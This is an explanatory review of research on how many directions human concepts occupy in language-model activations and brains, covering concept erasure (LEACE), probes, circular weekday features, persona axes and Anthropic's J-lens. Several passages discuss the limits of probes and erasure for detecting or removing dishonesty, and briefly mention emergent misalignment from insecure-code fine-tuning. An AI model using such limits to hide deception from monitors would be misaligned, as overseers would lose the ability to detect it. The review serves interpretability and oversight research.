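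Suppose a thousand electrodes responded only to how long a word is and how surprising it is, each weighting the two differently. The predictions for all thousand would then be combinations of two numbers, and the method would stop at two dimensions.

On the real data, the method stopped at tens of dimensions (20 on average for the podcast), which is 1–3% of the models' dimensions. Principal components generally needed hundreds to predict as well, so here too the directions of greatest variance were a poor indicator of which dimensions mattered for prediction. The small subspace often predicted held-out brain activity better than the full activation, presumably because the discarded dimensions had mostly added noise.

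The subspace also transferred between people. Paris and Finn estimated it from all participants but one, then fitted only the mapping from subspace to brain activity on the remaining participant. For the podcast and the fMRI stories, this approach needed about as many dimensions as a subspace estimated from that participant's own data. The difference was larger for the film data, but that dataset had three participants, so the subspace was estimated from two. The subspace transferred less well between datasets, though still better than principal components did.

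The final layer of the random network, which has learned nothing, significantly predicted activity at 90 electrodes in the podcast data, compared with 541 for the trained GPT-2. In the fMRI data the counts were much closer, at about 284,000 voxels for the random network and 317,000 for the trained one. These counts don't measure how accurate the predictions were. The random network can probably predict activity in so many voxels because it gives each word its own vector and mixes in the words before it. Paris and Finn pooled the random network with the trained ones when they estimated the rank, so the 1–3% doesn't specifically measure learned concepts.

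The directions also need not correspond to anything the model itself represents. The loudness of the speech was easier to read from the brain-predictive subspace than from the same number of principal components. The models had seen only a transcript, so some property of the words must have varied with loudness. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, warn more generally that apparent matches can result from overlooked confounds and fragile methods.

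The subspace's content also depended on the recording device. Paris and Finn measured which linguistic features were easier to read from the subspace than from the principal components. The two electrode datasets gave similar profiles (correlation 0.70), but neither resembled the fMRI profile (−0.11 and −0.12). Word concreteness, for instance, stood out only in the fMRI profile. If each device picks up somewhat different directions, the part of the model that corresponds to the brain is larger than any one recording suggests.

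A small set of directions can be enough for prediction even if the rest also contain relevant information. In BERT, for example, gender information was found both inside and outside the subspace that a classifier had identified for it. Reduced-rank regression looks only for a small set of directions that suffices, so it doesn't show whether the other 97–99% is irrelevant to the brain. Testing that would require removing the subspace and measuring how well a new model can predict from the remainder.

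### Giving models the same test as people

Another approach is to give a model the same task as human participants. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave two models, both long superseded, the 4.7 million odd-one-out questions that people had answered about objects in the THINGS database. ChatGPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision received the photographs. The team then fitted each model's choices with the method that had produced 66 dimensions from people's choices.

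The researchers kept 66 dimensions for both models to match the human number, so the equal counts are not a finding. Thirty-eight of the 66 had counterparts across the human set and both model sets, although a correlation of 0.2 was enough to count as a match. People had dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things that the models lacked, while ChatGPT-3.5 had separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks, and for wild animals and livestock. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) likewise found that a text-only model's representations diverged from human judgements on visual dimensions.

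The 66 dimensions also fitted Gemini less completely than they fitted people. They predicted 63.4% of Gemini's choices, while the maximum possible, given its consistency on repeated questions, was 73.8%. For people, they predicted 64.1% of choices, and the maximum was 67.2%. Part of what guided Gemini's choices therefore seems to lie outside the 66 dimensions, or has a form that this method can't express.

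More important for oversight, a model's answers can match human judgements more closely than its activations do. Du and colleagues compared the two in Qwen2-VL, an open model that takes images. Similarities derived from its answers correlated with human ones at 0.70, while similarities computed from its image features correlated at 0.42. The features came from the part of the model that processes images before passing them to the language model, which may explain some of the gap. For the text model Llama 3.1, the two correlations were nearly equal (0.51 and 0.49).

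In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues derived 20 million odd-one-out choices from the activations of VGG-16, a network closely related to the one in the SimDR study. For each set of three pictures, they found the most similar pair and treated the third picture as the odd one out. They applied the VICE method to both the network's choices and people's, and found 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

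Two raters, who didn't know whether a dimension came from humans or the network, judged most of the human dimensions to be semantic, such as "food-related", and many of the network's to be visual or a mixture of the two, such as "green and organic". Even dimensions that appeared to match could differ in detail. The network's "animal" dimension was strong for some pictures of cages and mesh, and weak for some pictures of animals. Somebody who looked only at its highest-scoring pictures would have named it correctly but misjudged what it responds to.

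The network's similarity table correlated with people's at 0.55, and it took 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95% of what the two had in common. Six dimensions were enough for animals in SimDR, but the pictures here covered 1,854 kinds of object.

The best-matched dimensions may not be specific to humans. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* found that, among 162 vision models, those that shared more dimensions with other models better predicted activity in the visual cortex of macaques (correlation 0.74). Networks, monkeys and people may converge on these dimensions because they all deal with the same visual world.

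### What the measurements can detect

The VGG-16 study's count of 68 dimensions for people is weak evidence that human object knowledge has only about 68 dimensions. The same odd-one-out test reduced a VGG-16 layer with 4,096 features to 70 dimensions, which captured 84% of the variance in similarity between images. The fit started with 150 dimensions, so it could not have returned more.

The same goes for the other studies, because every design limits how high a rank researchers can find. As with psychological maps, that limit depends on the items and questions they choose.

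Noise lowers the ceiling further. If the *k*-th dimension of a brain response has a variance of 1/*k*, and the scanner adds noise with a variance of 0.05 to every dimension, the signal is at least as strong as the noise in only the first 20 dimensions. Halving the noise would raise that number to 40 without any change in the brain. Paris and Finn leave open whether their low rank comes from coarse recordings or from information that the language models lack. Their stopping rule also contributes to the low rank, because a prediction with 99% of the peak correlation explains about 98% of the variance that the best one explains, and the last 2% could be spread over any number of dimensions.

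The result can depend greatly on how a concept is read from the model. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025) compared the Pythia language models with human similarity ratings of word pairs. The cosine similarity of single-word vectors from the last layer had a correlation of at most 0.25 with the ratings. The team then identified the neurons that distinguish sentences about each concept from other sentences, and measured how much these sets of neurons overlap between two concepts. This overlap had a correlation of 0.79 with the ratings, close to the 0.84 agreement between people.

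### The long tail in visual cortex

If low ranks come partly from the measurements, better measurements should reveal more dimensions. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) tested this in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, using fMRI recordings of eight people who each saw up to 10,000 photographs several times. The repeats let them separate signal from noise, because only the response to the picture itself should recur. They found dimensions along which responses to the first and second viewing varied together, then checked whether the responses still varied together for pictures held out of the analysis. They also averaged over groups of neighbouring dimensions to detect signals too weak to find one dimension at a time.

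They found reliable signal across almost four orders of magnitude, from the first dimension to the thousands. Variance followed a power law, with the variance of the *k*th dimension falling roughly as *k* to the power −1.6. The tenth dimension therefore has about a fortieth of the variance of the first, and the hundredth about a fortieth of that. The first ten would hold some 80% of the total, so an analysis that kept only those would capture most of the variance but miss thousands of dimensions that respond reliably to what a person sees.

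People share many of these dimensions. Using 766 pictures that all eight people had seen, Gauthaman and colleagues found shared signal over slightly more than two orders of magnitude, and they expect to find more with more pictures. They had to rotate each person's responses to match another's to find this signal. When they aligned only the brains' anatomy, it disappeared after about ten dimensions.

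They argue that standard methods, including regression from a model to the brain, largely miss this tail because high-variance dimensions dominate the score. When they reduced one person's data to ten principal components, a common measure of similarity between two brains hardly changed. The 20 dimensions from the podcast study are therefore best read as a minimum for what language models and listeners share, and a model's other dimensions may also relate to human thought.

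Gauthaman and colleagues studied vision, and the tail may differ in language areas. Nobody knows yet what most of the weaker dimensions represent, or whether people can use them to make judgements. Linear methods can also exaggerate dimensionality, because a curve can wind through many dimensions even though one number is enough to specify a position on it. A nonlinear description of the same brain activity might need far fewer dimensions.

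## How many directions does one concept need, and how many do all of them need together?

Some researchers use similarity ratings and brain recordings to estimate how many directions many concepts need together. Others start from a single label, such as the gender of the person a text describes, and look for the smallest set of directions that encodes it. When the label has two values, a probe can often read it almost perfectly from one direction, but the rest of the activation may hold the same information, so the concept isn't necessarily one-dimensional.

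### Reading a concept and removing it

Consider an activation with two numbers. The first is a label (1 for a dishonest statement, 0 for an honest one) plus random noise, and the second is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives the label exactly, so the best probe reads along the direction (1, −1). The difference between the average dishonest and the average honest activation points along (1, 0), because the label affects only the first number.

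Deleting the probe's direction leaves the sum of the two numbers, which equals the label plus twice the noise, so a new probe can still recover some information about the label. The label is therefore readable from (1, −1) but not contained in it. Deleting the first number instead leaves only noise, even though the first number alone gave a noisy reading of the label. An overseer needs only a direction that reads dishonesty to detect it, but needs a subspace that contains dishonesty to remove it or measure how much room it takes up.

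Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a classifier to predict a concept, deletes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats this on what remains until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to do it in one step. They proved that a linear classifier can do no better than ignore the activation, as measured by the usual training losses, exactly when every class has the same average activation. Erasing a concept then only requires moving the averages together. For two classes, their formula reduces to

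r(x) = x − [w · (x − μ)] δ, with w = Σ⁻¹δ / (δ · Σ⁻¹δ)

where μ is the overall average, δ is the difference between the two class averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The vector w acts as a probe, and the formula subtracts whatever it reads along δ. In the example, w is (1, −1) and δ is (1, 0), so LEACE reads the label exactly, takes it out of the first number and leaves the noise in both numbers untouched. If the activations vary equally in all directions, w and δ point the same way. Removing a concept by steering is then a special case of LEACE, as *MidSteer* (2026) proves.

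With *k* classes, LEACE removes at most *k* − 1 dimensions, because the deviations of the class averages from the overall average, weighted by class size, add up to zero. Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with INLP on 18 parts of speech in BERT, whose activations have 768 dimensions. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still do better than guessing. Erasure did the most damage at layer 11 with LEACE but at layer 6 with INLP, so the methods also lead to different conclusions about where BERT relies on parts of speech. Deleting 360 dimensions presumably destroys much besides grammar, so I trust the LEACE result more.

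Erasing small subspaces can still have large effects. Using LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random subspaces of the same rank left it at 0.69.

Even with this guarantee, a linear score can still help tell two classes apart when their averages are equal, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. Suppose honest statements always score 0, while dishonest ones score 1 three times in four and −3 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so LEACE would change nothing, yet a dishonest statement outscores an honest one 75% of the time. Later layers of the network are nonlinear and could separate the two classes completely. The rank that LEACE finds is therefore only the number of dimensions along which the averages differ, and the model may encode more about the concept.

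### Testing whether a subspace holds a concept

Naowarat and colleagues test for containment by measuring retention inside a subspace and leakage outside it. They use two more measures to test whether the subspace also holds information about a second concept. Purity is a probe's error rate for the second concept inside the subspace, and interference is its error rate for that concept outside the subspace. A probe could read profession but not gender from an ideal profession subspace, and deleting that subspace would leave gender as readable as before.

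For gender in BERT, a probe that saw everything except the ordinary classifier's direction still reached 98.7% accuracy, compared with 58.6% after LEACE and 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. Profession, with 28 classes, was harder to isolate:

| Method | Profession accuracy inside (retention) | Profession accuracy outside (leakage) | Gender error inside (purity) | Gender error outside (interference) |
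|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic classifier | 77.7% | 63.8% | 13.5% | 0.8% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 76.0% | 63.0% | 26.6% | 0.8% |
| PCA of class averages | 72.2% | 29.8% | 0.8% | 14.8% |
| Covariance with the label | 72.0% | 30.0% | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| LEACE | 76.0% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 15.1% |
| Random subspace | 53.4% | 74.3% | 4.6% | 0.9% |
| Reference value for a good score | 74.7% | 30.0% | 46.5% | 0.9% |

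The reference values come from probing the whole activation or from always guessing the most common label. Both classifier methods leave much of the profession information outside their subspaces. The subspaces from the other three methods contain it about as well as possible, but deleting them raises the error in predicting gender from 0.9% to around 15%. Some of this overlap between profession and gender is probably unavoidable, because the proportion of women differs between the professions in the dataset.

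The row for random subspaces shows that a probe can succeed without revealing much about where a concept is. A probe confined to 28 random directions, less than 4% of BERT's dimensions, identified gender with only 4.6% error. BERT spreads information about gender so widely that almost any moderately large part of the activation contains enough for a probe to work. If the same is true of dishonesty in a larger model, an accurate dishonesty probe may be using a small fraction of what the model encodes about dishonesty.

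Even the directions LEACE removes capture all of a concept only in the data used to fit them. Naowarat and colleagues used LEACE to erase 39 phones (speech sounds such as "s" or "ee") from the representations of HuBERT, a model trained on recorded speech. They fitted LEACE on one group of speakers and tested it on another. A new probe still identified 29.6% of the phones correctly, compared with 7.8% by guessing.

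### How large single concepts turn out to be

Some published sizes count coordinates rather than rank. Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, used 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of several properties, such as "She passed the exam" and "She failed the exam" for polarity. They ordered the 768 coordinates of each model's sentence embeddings by how well they separated the two sentences, then added coordinates until a classifier reached 95% of the accuracy it had with all of them. GPT-2 needed 8 coordinates for quantity ("two cookies" against "several cookies") and 28 for polarity, BERT needed 9 and 8, and MPNet needed 20 and 6. Active against passive voice took one coordinate in GPT-2 but 263 in MPNet.

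The classifier is linear, so it predicts the label from one direction, however many coordinates it uses. These figures, such as the 28 for polarity in GPT-2, therefore measure how widely that direction is spread over the model's coordinates, not the concept's rank. They would change if we rotated the axes.

A concept's estimated direction also changes with the training data. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, measured this for 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "town". For each concept they generated 5,000 texts that expressed it and 5,000 that didn't, then trained 1,000 probes, each on a random sample of 1,000 texts of either kind. They summarised the resulting vectors as a Gaussian distribution, called the Gaussian concept subspace, with a mean and a separate variance for every coordinate. Vectors drawn from near the mean could make movie reviews more joyful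 while keeping the text fluent.

The cloud of probe directions has some width along every coordinate, so it isn't a low-dimensional subspace, despite its name. Its width also doesn't show that the concept has several facets, because probes trained on different samples pick up different noise and would form a cloud even if the concept had exactly one direction. More training data should shrink the spread caused by noise, while any spread from real facets would remain.

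In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) look for facets more directly. They train a nonlinear classifier, find the directions in which small changes to the activation most affect its output, and can keep several of these per concept. Using the best single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, their method was 82.0% accurate on a general test for hallucinations, compared with 78.6% for linear regression and 71.0% for logistic regression. On a question-answering test from the same benchmark, logistic regression did slightly better than their method (92.8% against 91.6%). So a single direction misses something for some concepts but not all, though the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of extra directions from that of a nonlinear classifier.

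### Circles, and the gaps in them

The clearest examples of concepts that need more than one direction are days and months, which some models represent as circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a truly multi-dimensional feature as one that is irreducible, meaning that no rotation or shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might fail this test, because a model could represent them as two independent one-dimensional features. Dog breed also fails if each breed has its own direction, because a dog has only one breed and so the directions are never active together. A circle passes because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position to at most two values.

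Engels and colleagues searched for features that need more than one dimension by grouping entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary that point in similar directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found circles for the days of the week and the months. They also changed activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to show that these models use the circles for calendar arithmetic. Erasing seven unrelated classes could take six dimensions, but two would be enough for the days of the week if the average activations for the seven days lay exactly in a plane.

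If a model represents weekdays on a continuous circle, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should mean something, perhaps late Monday night. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by moving an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps and measuring how activations in later layers changed. They changed little near each weekday and rapidly in between, which is consistent with seven separate states.

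Almost all of the variation between clock hours (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane. Within the plane, stating a time shifted the activation by at most 6.3°, about as far as adding an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy", whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Moving the activation along the circle barely affected the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, but moving it along a direction outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. The weekday concept still has rank two, but most points in its plane seem to represent nothing in particular, so an overseer who finds a concept's subspace can't assume that every position in it has a meaning.

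### A few directions for hundreds of characters

A language model can play many characters, and developers train it to stay close to one of them, a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) estimated how many directions these characters share. They prompted three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in character. They then averaged the activations over each role's answers, with separate averages for fully and partly convincing performances. This gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

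According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a PCA of these vectors captured 70% of the variance with 4 components in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. Capturing that much would take about 280 components if 400 vectors had the same length and pointed in unrelated directions. In all three models, the first component separated roles that resemble the default assistant, such as evaluator and reviewer, from roles such as bard or ghost. Lu and colleagues then defined an "Assistant Axis" as the default assistant's average activation minus the average over the roles. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to take on other identities, and keeping its activations within their normal range along the axis reduced harmful responses.

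This is good evidence that related concepts can share a small subspace, but weaker evidence that the subspace contains everything an overseer might ask about a model's character. Averaging over many answers removes whatever varies from one answer to the next, and the remaining 30% of the variance may include distinctions that matter, such as that between a strict reviewer and a dishonest one. On ordinary chat responses, the persona components accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects the response's topic and sentence structure.

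Further training can also change the number. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. Ten components with equal variance give a ratio of 10, while two with variances of 9 and 1 give only about 1.2. By this measure, a version of Qwen3 fine-tuned on insecure code represented personas in fewer effective directions than before, especially near the output.

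### From one concept to all of them

If each concept had its own independent direction, 768 of them would fill GPT-2's activation space. Sparse autoencoders learn dictionaries with far more directions than that. Joseph Bloom trained the GPT-2 dictionaries that Engels and colleagues searched, and each lists 24,576 directions, or 32 for every dimension. Anthropic has trained one with about 34 million directions on Claude 3 Sonnet. Even if people could name only a tenth of the directions in a GPT-2 dictionary, there would be more than three times as many named directions as dimensions. The directions tied to words in GPT-2's vocabulary also outnumber its dimensions.

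The size of a dictionary doesn't show how many directions its entries span together, though, because researchers choose the size before training, and dozens of entries can lie in the same plane to cover one circle. But a dictionary can only reconstruct activations within the span of its entries, so if it approximates them well, that span must include nearly every direction in which activations vary much. The nameable entries could still have a small joint span, but only if training had somehow separated them from the others, and the small rank of each concept is no reason to expect that.

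How fast the joint span grows probably depends on which concepts can be present together. Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, trained a small network to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features were split into two groups of 20, with at most one feature from each group present at a time. After training, each group occupied a 5-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces were at right angles. Features in the same group can share dimensions without interfering because they are never present together. Features from different groups often are, so training put them in separate subspaces.

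By the same reasoning, a model could fit a hundred nationalities into a few dimensions, because most people in its texts have only one. But many of the concepts that matter for oversight can apply at the same time. A model can be deceptive, aware that it is being tested and trying to please the user, so we should expect such concepts to need separate directions.

Huang and Hahn also divided the activation spaces of real models into perpendicular subspaces, without using any labels. In one test, they told Qwen2.5 1.5B that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asked for the field of the prize. Across many such prompts, the model repeated the false answer about 60% of the time. When they replaced the contents of a single 256-dimensional subspace with those from a prompt about a made-up person, about whom the model had no stored knowledge, it always repeated the false answer. A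 separate 64-dimensional subspace mattered only for using information from the prompt. The two subspaces together take up about a fifth of the model's 1,536 dimensions.

In GPT-2, individual subspaces held the current word, the word before it, its position in the text, and the topic. The researchers could interpret most of the subspaces, but not all of the small ones. I take this as evidence against a small joint span, because recognisable content was spread over much of the space. This evidence is limited because a label like "topic" describes a subspace only roughly. The method also starts with blocks of at least 32 dimensions and assigns every dimension to some block, so it could not isolate a concept that needs only one direction or leave part of the space unassigned.

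A direct measurement would add human concepts one at a time and record how the span of their directions in a language model grows. Naowarat and colleagues came close to this in speech experiments on one open-ended concept, speaker identity. They estimated speaker subspaces of increasing size from 1,172 people and tested them on 40 new people. A probe using all 768 dimensions identified the right speaker 80.0% of the time, compared with 2.7% for guessing.

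| Dimensions in the speaker subspace | Speaker accuracy inside | Speaker accuracy outside |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9% | 39.7% |
| 100 | 70.2% | 23.8% |
| 200 | 73.8% | 15.4% |
| 500 | 77.4% | 6.9% |
| 700 | 79.0% | 3.7% |

Forty dimensions give most of the accuracy, but the rest of the information is spread across nearly the whole space, as in visual cortex. Larger subspaces also contain more information about other concepts. A probe identified only 11% of phones correctly from a 40-dimensional speaker subspace, but about 70% from a 500-dimensional one. Naowarat and colleagues expect the same difficulty with any concept that has no fixed list of values, such as faces or the world's languages. There is no fixed list of all human concepts either, so I expect their combined span in a language model to grow as more concepts are included, until it fills most or all of the space.

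When there are more concepts than dimensions, an activation alone doesn't determine which concepts are present. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an activation as approximately a fixed linear mixture of the log-probabilities of every value of every concept, given the text. With too few dimensions, recovering the concepts from that mixture is like solving two equations with three unknowns. Many answers fit equally well, and choosing one requires an extra assumption, such as that few concepts are present at a time. The theory assumes that human-interpretable concepts generate the text, so it can't show whether a model also uses concepts of its own.

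## How much of its internal activity can a language model put into words?

A language model's vocabulary can serve as a long list of human concepts, because it contains every token the model can output, often 100,000 or more, and many of them are whole words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used this list to estimate how much of an activation consists of things the model could say. Their method finds one direction for each token. Typically, only about 25 of these directions are active at once, and together they account for less than a tenth of the activation's variance. Yet changing them often changes what the model says and what it concludes.

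Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) wrote *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* at Anthropic's invitation. They largely accept the original paper's central findings but doubt that its method identifies exactly the concepts the model uses. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the commentators, also replicated the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

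### One direction for every word

Suppose we slightly change a middle-layer activation and let the model finish its computation. The final-layer activation shifts a little at the same token, and also at later tokens, because attention carries information forward. For small changes, the shift is proportional to the change. The Jacobian is the matrix whose entries each give the shift in one number of the final-layer activation per unit of change in one number of the middle-layer activation.

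The Jacobian depends on the text. In a recipe, strengthening "lemon" might make the model more likely to say "juice", and in a complaint about a used car, "refund". In most texts, though, it should also make the model slightly more likely to say "lemon" at some point. To isolate this general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 texts, and within each text over every position *t* and all positions *t′* from *t* onwards:

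J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the residual stream at position *t* in the layer being studied, and each layer has its own J. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team used the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last layer sometimes made the results noisier.

The model's output matrix, W, turns a final-layer activation into a score for every token. Multiplying W by J gives WJ, whose rows are the J-lens vectors, one per token. Each vector is a direction in the layer of interest, and moving an activation along it makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to output that token now or later. To read an activation with the J-lens, one multiplies it by J, normalises the result, applies W and ranks the tokens by score.

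In a small example, activations have two numbers and the vocabulary has three words. The rows of W are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (0.7, 0.7) for "pet", and the later layers swap the two numbers. The J-lens vectors are then (0, 1) for "cat", (1, 0) for "dog" and (0.7, 0.7) for "pet". The activation (3, 0.5) scores 3 for "dog", 2.45 for "pet" and 0.5 for "cat". An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly to the middle-layer activation and would wrongly put "cat" first.

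Another older method, the tuned lens, trains a linear map to predict the model's final output from a middle-layer activation. Nanda explains that this map also picks up what the model will probably compute later. On a question whose answer was "red" because the planet was Mars, the tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way through the model, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". Across six kinds of prompt with a known unspoken step, the J-lens found that step more reliably than either older method, even when the team averaged over only ten texts. Nanda attributes most of its measured advantage over the logit lens to including later tokens.

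### The J-space is not a subspace

Claude, like GPT-2, has more word directions than dimensions, and in the middle layers the J-lens vectors span most of the residual stream. We can therefore write almost any activation as a weighted sum of these vectors. If we defined the verbal part of an activation as the part within their span, nearly the whole activation would count as verbal.

Gurnee and colleagues instead limit how many vectors the sum may contain. Their J-space is the set of all points

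c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ

where the *v*s are any *k* J-lens vectors and none of the coefficients is negative. They usually set *k* to 25 or less. Each choice of *k* vectors gives a cone, which contains every point reachable with those *k* words, and the J-space is the union of all these cones.

With *k* = 1, the J-space of the three-word model consists of three rays from the origin. The rays span the whole plane but cover none of its area, so an activation picked at random is almost certainly not on any of them. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has nearly 10¹⁰⁰ sets of 25 tokens, and the J-space has one cone for each set.

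The J-space is not a subspace, because adding two of its points does not always give another point in it. If two points each use 25 words and share none, their sum will generally need 50, which is more than the J-space allows. The non-verbal part of an activation is whatever remains after subtracting the nearest point in the J-space, and it is not confined to a fixed set of dimensions.

The J-space has one pattern for every token, so only the part in use at any moment is small. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), could suggest otherwise because it calls the J-space a "small collection" of patterns. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists whose theory of conscious access in the brain inspired the study, stress that the J-space isn't a linear subspace, despite its name. Its directions use the same units that carry everything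 else.

In the layers where single-word concepts are readable, the J-lens vectors appear to span a large subspace. In roughly the first third of the layers, they collapse into a small one, but the readings there are mostly noise, so this is not evidence that human concepts fit into a few dimensions. The team measured the spread of vectors for the whole vocabulary, which includes punctuation, pieces of words and strings of code. The vectors for meaningful words alone may spread somewhat less.

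### About 25 words at a time

Gurnee and colleagues counted the active directions by rebuilding activations from J-lens vectors, adding at each step one that helped explain what was still missing. To allow for chance fits, they repeated the procedure with an equally large set of random directions. They stopped counting when another J-lens vector improved the fit by less than another random one. The count was near zero in the first third of the layers, then levelled off at a median of about 25.

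At that count, the J-lens vectors explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance than the random vectors did. In a model with 100,000 tokens and 10,000 dimensions, the 25 best-fitting random directions would capture about 3% of any activation. The best 25-word approximation may therefore capture a few percentage points more than the published figure, but random directions would capture those extra points too.

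Dehaene and Naccache suspect that 25 active directions represent fewer than 25 ideas, because several tokens can describe facets of one object or scene. An experiment with word lists supports them. The model read lists of 80 words, and at each comma the researchers counted how many of the listed words ranked among the top 25 J-lens readings in at least one middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read ranked that high, and only one or two did in a single layer.

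When all the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list was present after the first few items, including words the model hadn't reached yet. The model was apparently representing the category, which the J-lens could show only as individual members. When a list moved from animals to colours, the animals largely disappeared within a few words.

The count could also be too low. Patrick Butlin and colleagues point out that the J-lens can't count a concept that doesn't match any token. Nobody has measured whether this undercount is larger than the overcount from redundant tokens.

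Gurnee and colleagues also measured how many features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary resemble words. They counted a feature as word-like if its direction strongly favoured a few tokens rather than weakly favouring many. Excluding features that mainly prepare the next token, the word-like share of the dictionary peaked at about 15%, in the middle layers. This figure depends on the threshold for "word-like", but like the variance estimate, it suggests that most of what the model represents has no single-word name.

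### Splitting a concept in two

If the J-space holds so little of an activation, the rest might be just as important for what the model says. To find out, the team began with a simple swap. They asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens reading, and Claude answered "Soccer". They then exchanged soccer for rugby in the activations:

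h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), with c = V⁺h

The matrix V contains the J-lens vectors for the two sports, and its pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the amount of each vector in the activation, even if the two overlap. The operation σ swaps these amounts, so an activation with 5 units of soccer and 1 of rugby ends up with 1 of soccer and 5 of rugby. The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same. After the swap, Claude answered "Rugby".

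This result isn't very surprising, since the J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words. A harder test is to check whether other parts of the model's representation of rugby would have worked too. This required concept vectors that didn't come from the J-lens, so the researchers asked Claude to talk about a concept, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts.

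The researchers split each concept vector into a word part, which was the best combination of 16 J-lens vectors they could find, and a remainder. The word part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. Some of that may be a chance fit, because 16 random directions would capture about 2% under the assumptions used above.

The team then scaled both parts to the same length and repeated the swap in 14 categories, including sports, countries and animals. They chose targets that were not already among the model's ten most likely answers and counted how often the swap moved the target into the top five.

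| What the team swapped | Target reached the top five |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% |
| Word part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |
| Remainder, with J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% |

The last row tests whether the remainder's small effect was indirect. Later layers might detect rugby from the remainder and write it into the J-space, where it could affect the answer. The researchers blocked this route by holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from an undisturbed run, at every position and layer. The remainder then had no effect.

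However, scaling both parts to the same length favours the word part. That part has 6.5% of the concept vector's squared length, or about a quarter of its length, so the scaling enlarges it nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The figures of 59% and 5% therefore compare the two parts at equal strength, not at their natural strengths.

In a second experiment, which helps with this problem, the researchers told Claude that a thought might have been implanted in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" while Claude was reading the question, Claude named lightning at the point in its reply where it was supposed to identify the thought, and not before. The word part of a concept vector produced such reports almost as often as a pure J-lens vector. The rest of the vector is naturally longer than the word part, but it seldom produced them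 even at several times the strength, so the extra length wouldn't make up the difference.

### Unspoken steps in reasoning

The J-lens is designed to find content that a model can report, so its success on unspoken reasoning is more informative than its success on reported content. In one example, Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Claude must identify the spider to answer, but the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

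The swap would also work if the vector for "spider" contained a bit of "8". If so, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8". Nanda found this persuasive. But on some of the prompts in the Qwen replication, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the evidence against the simpler explanation is weaker there.

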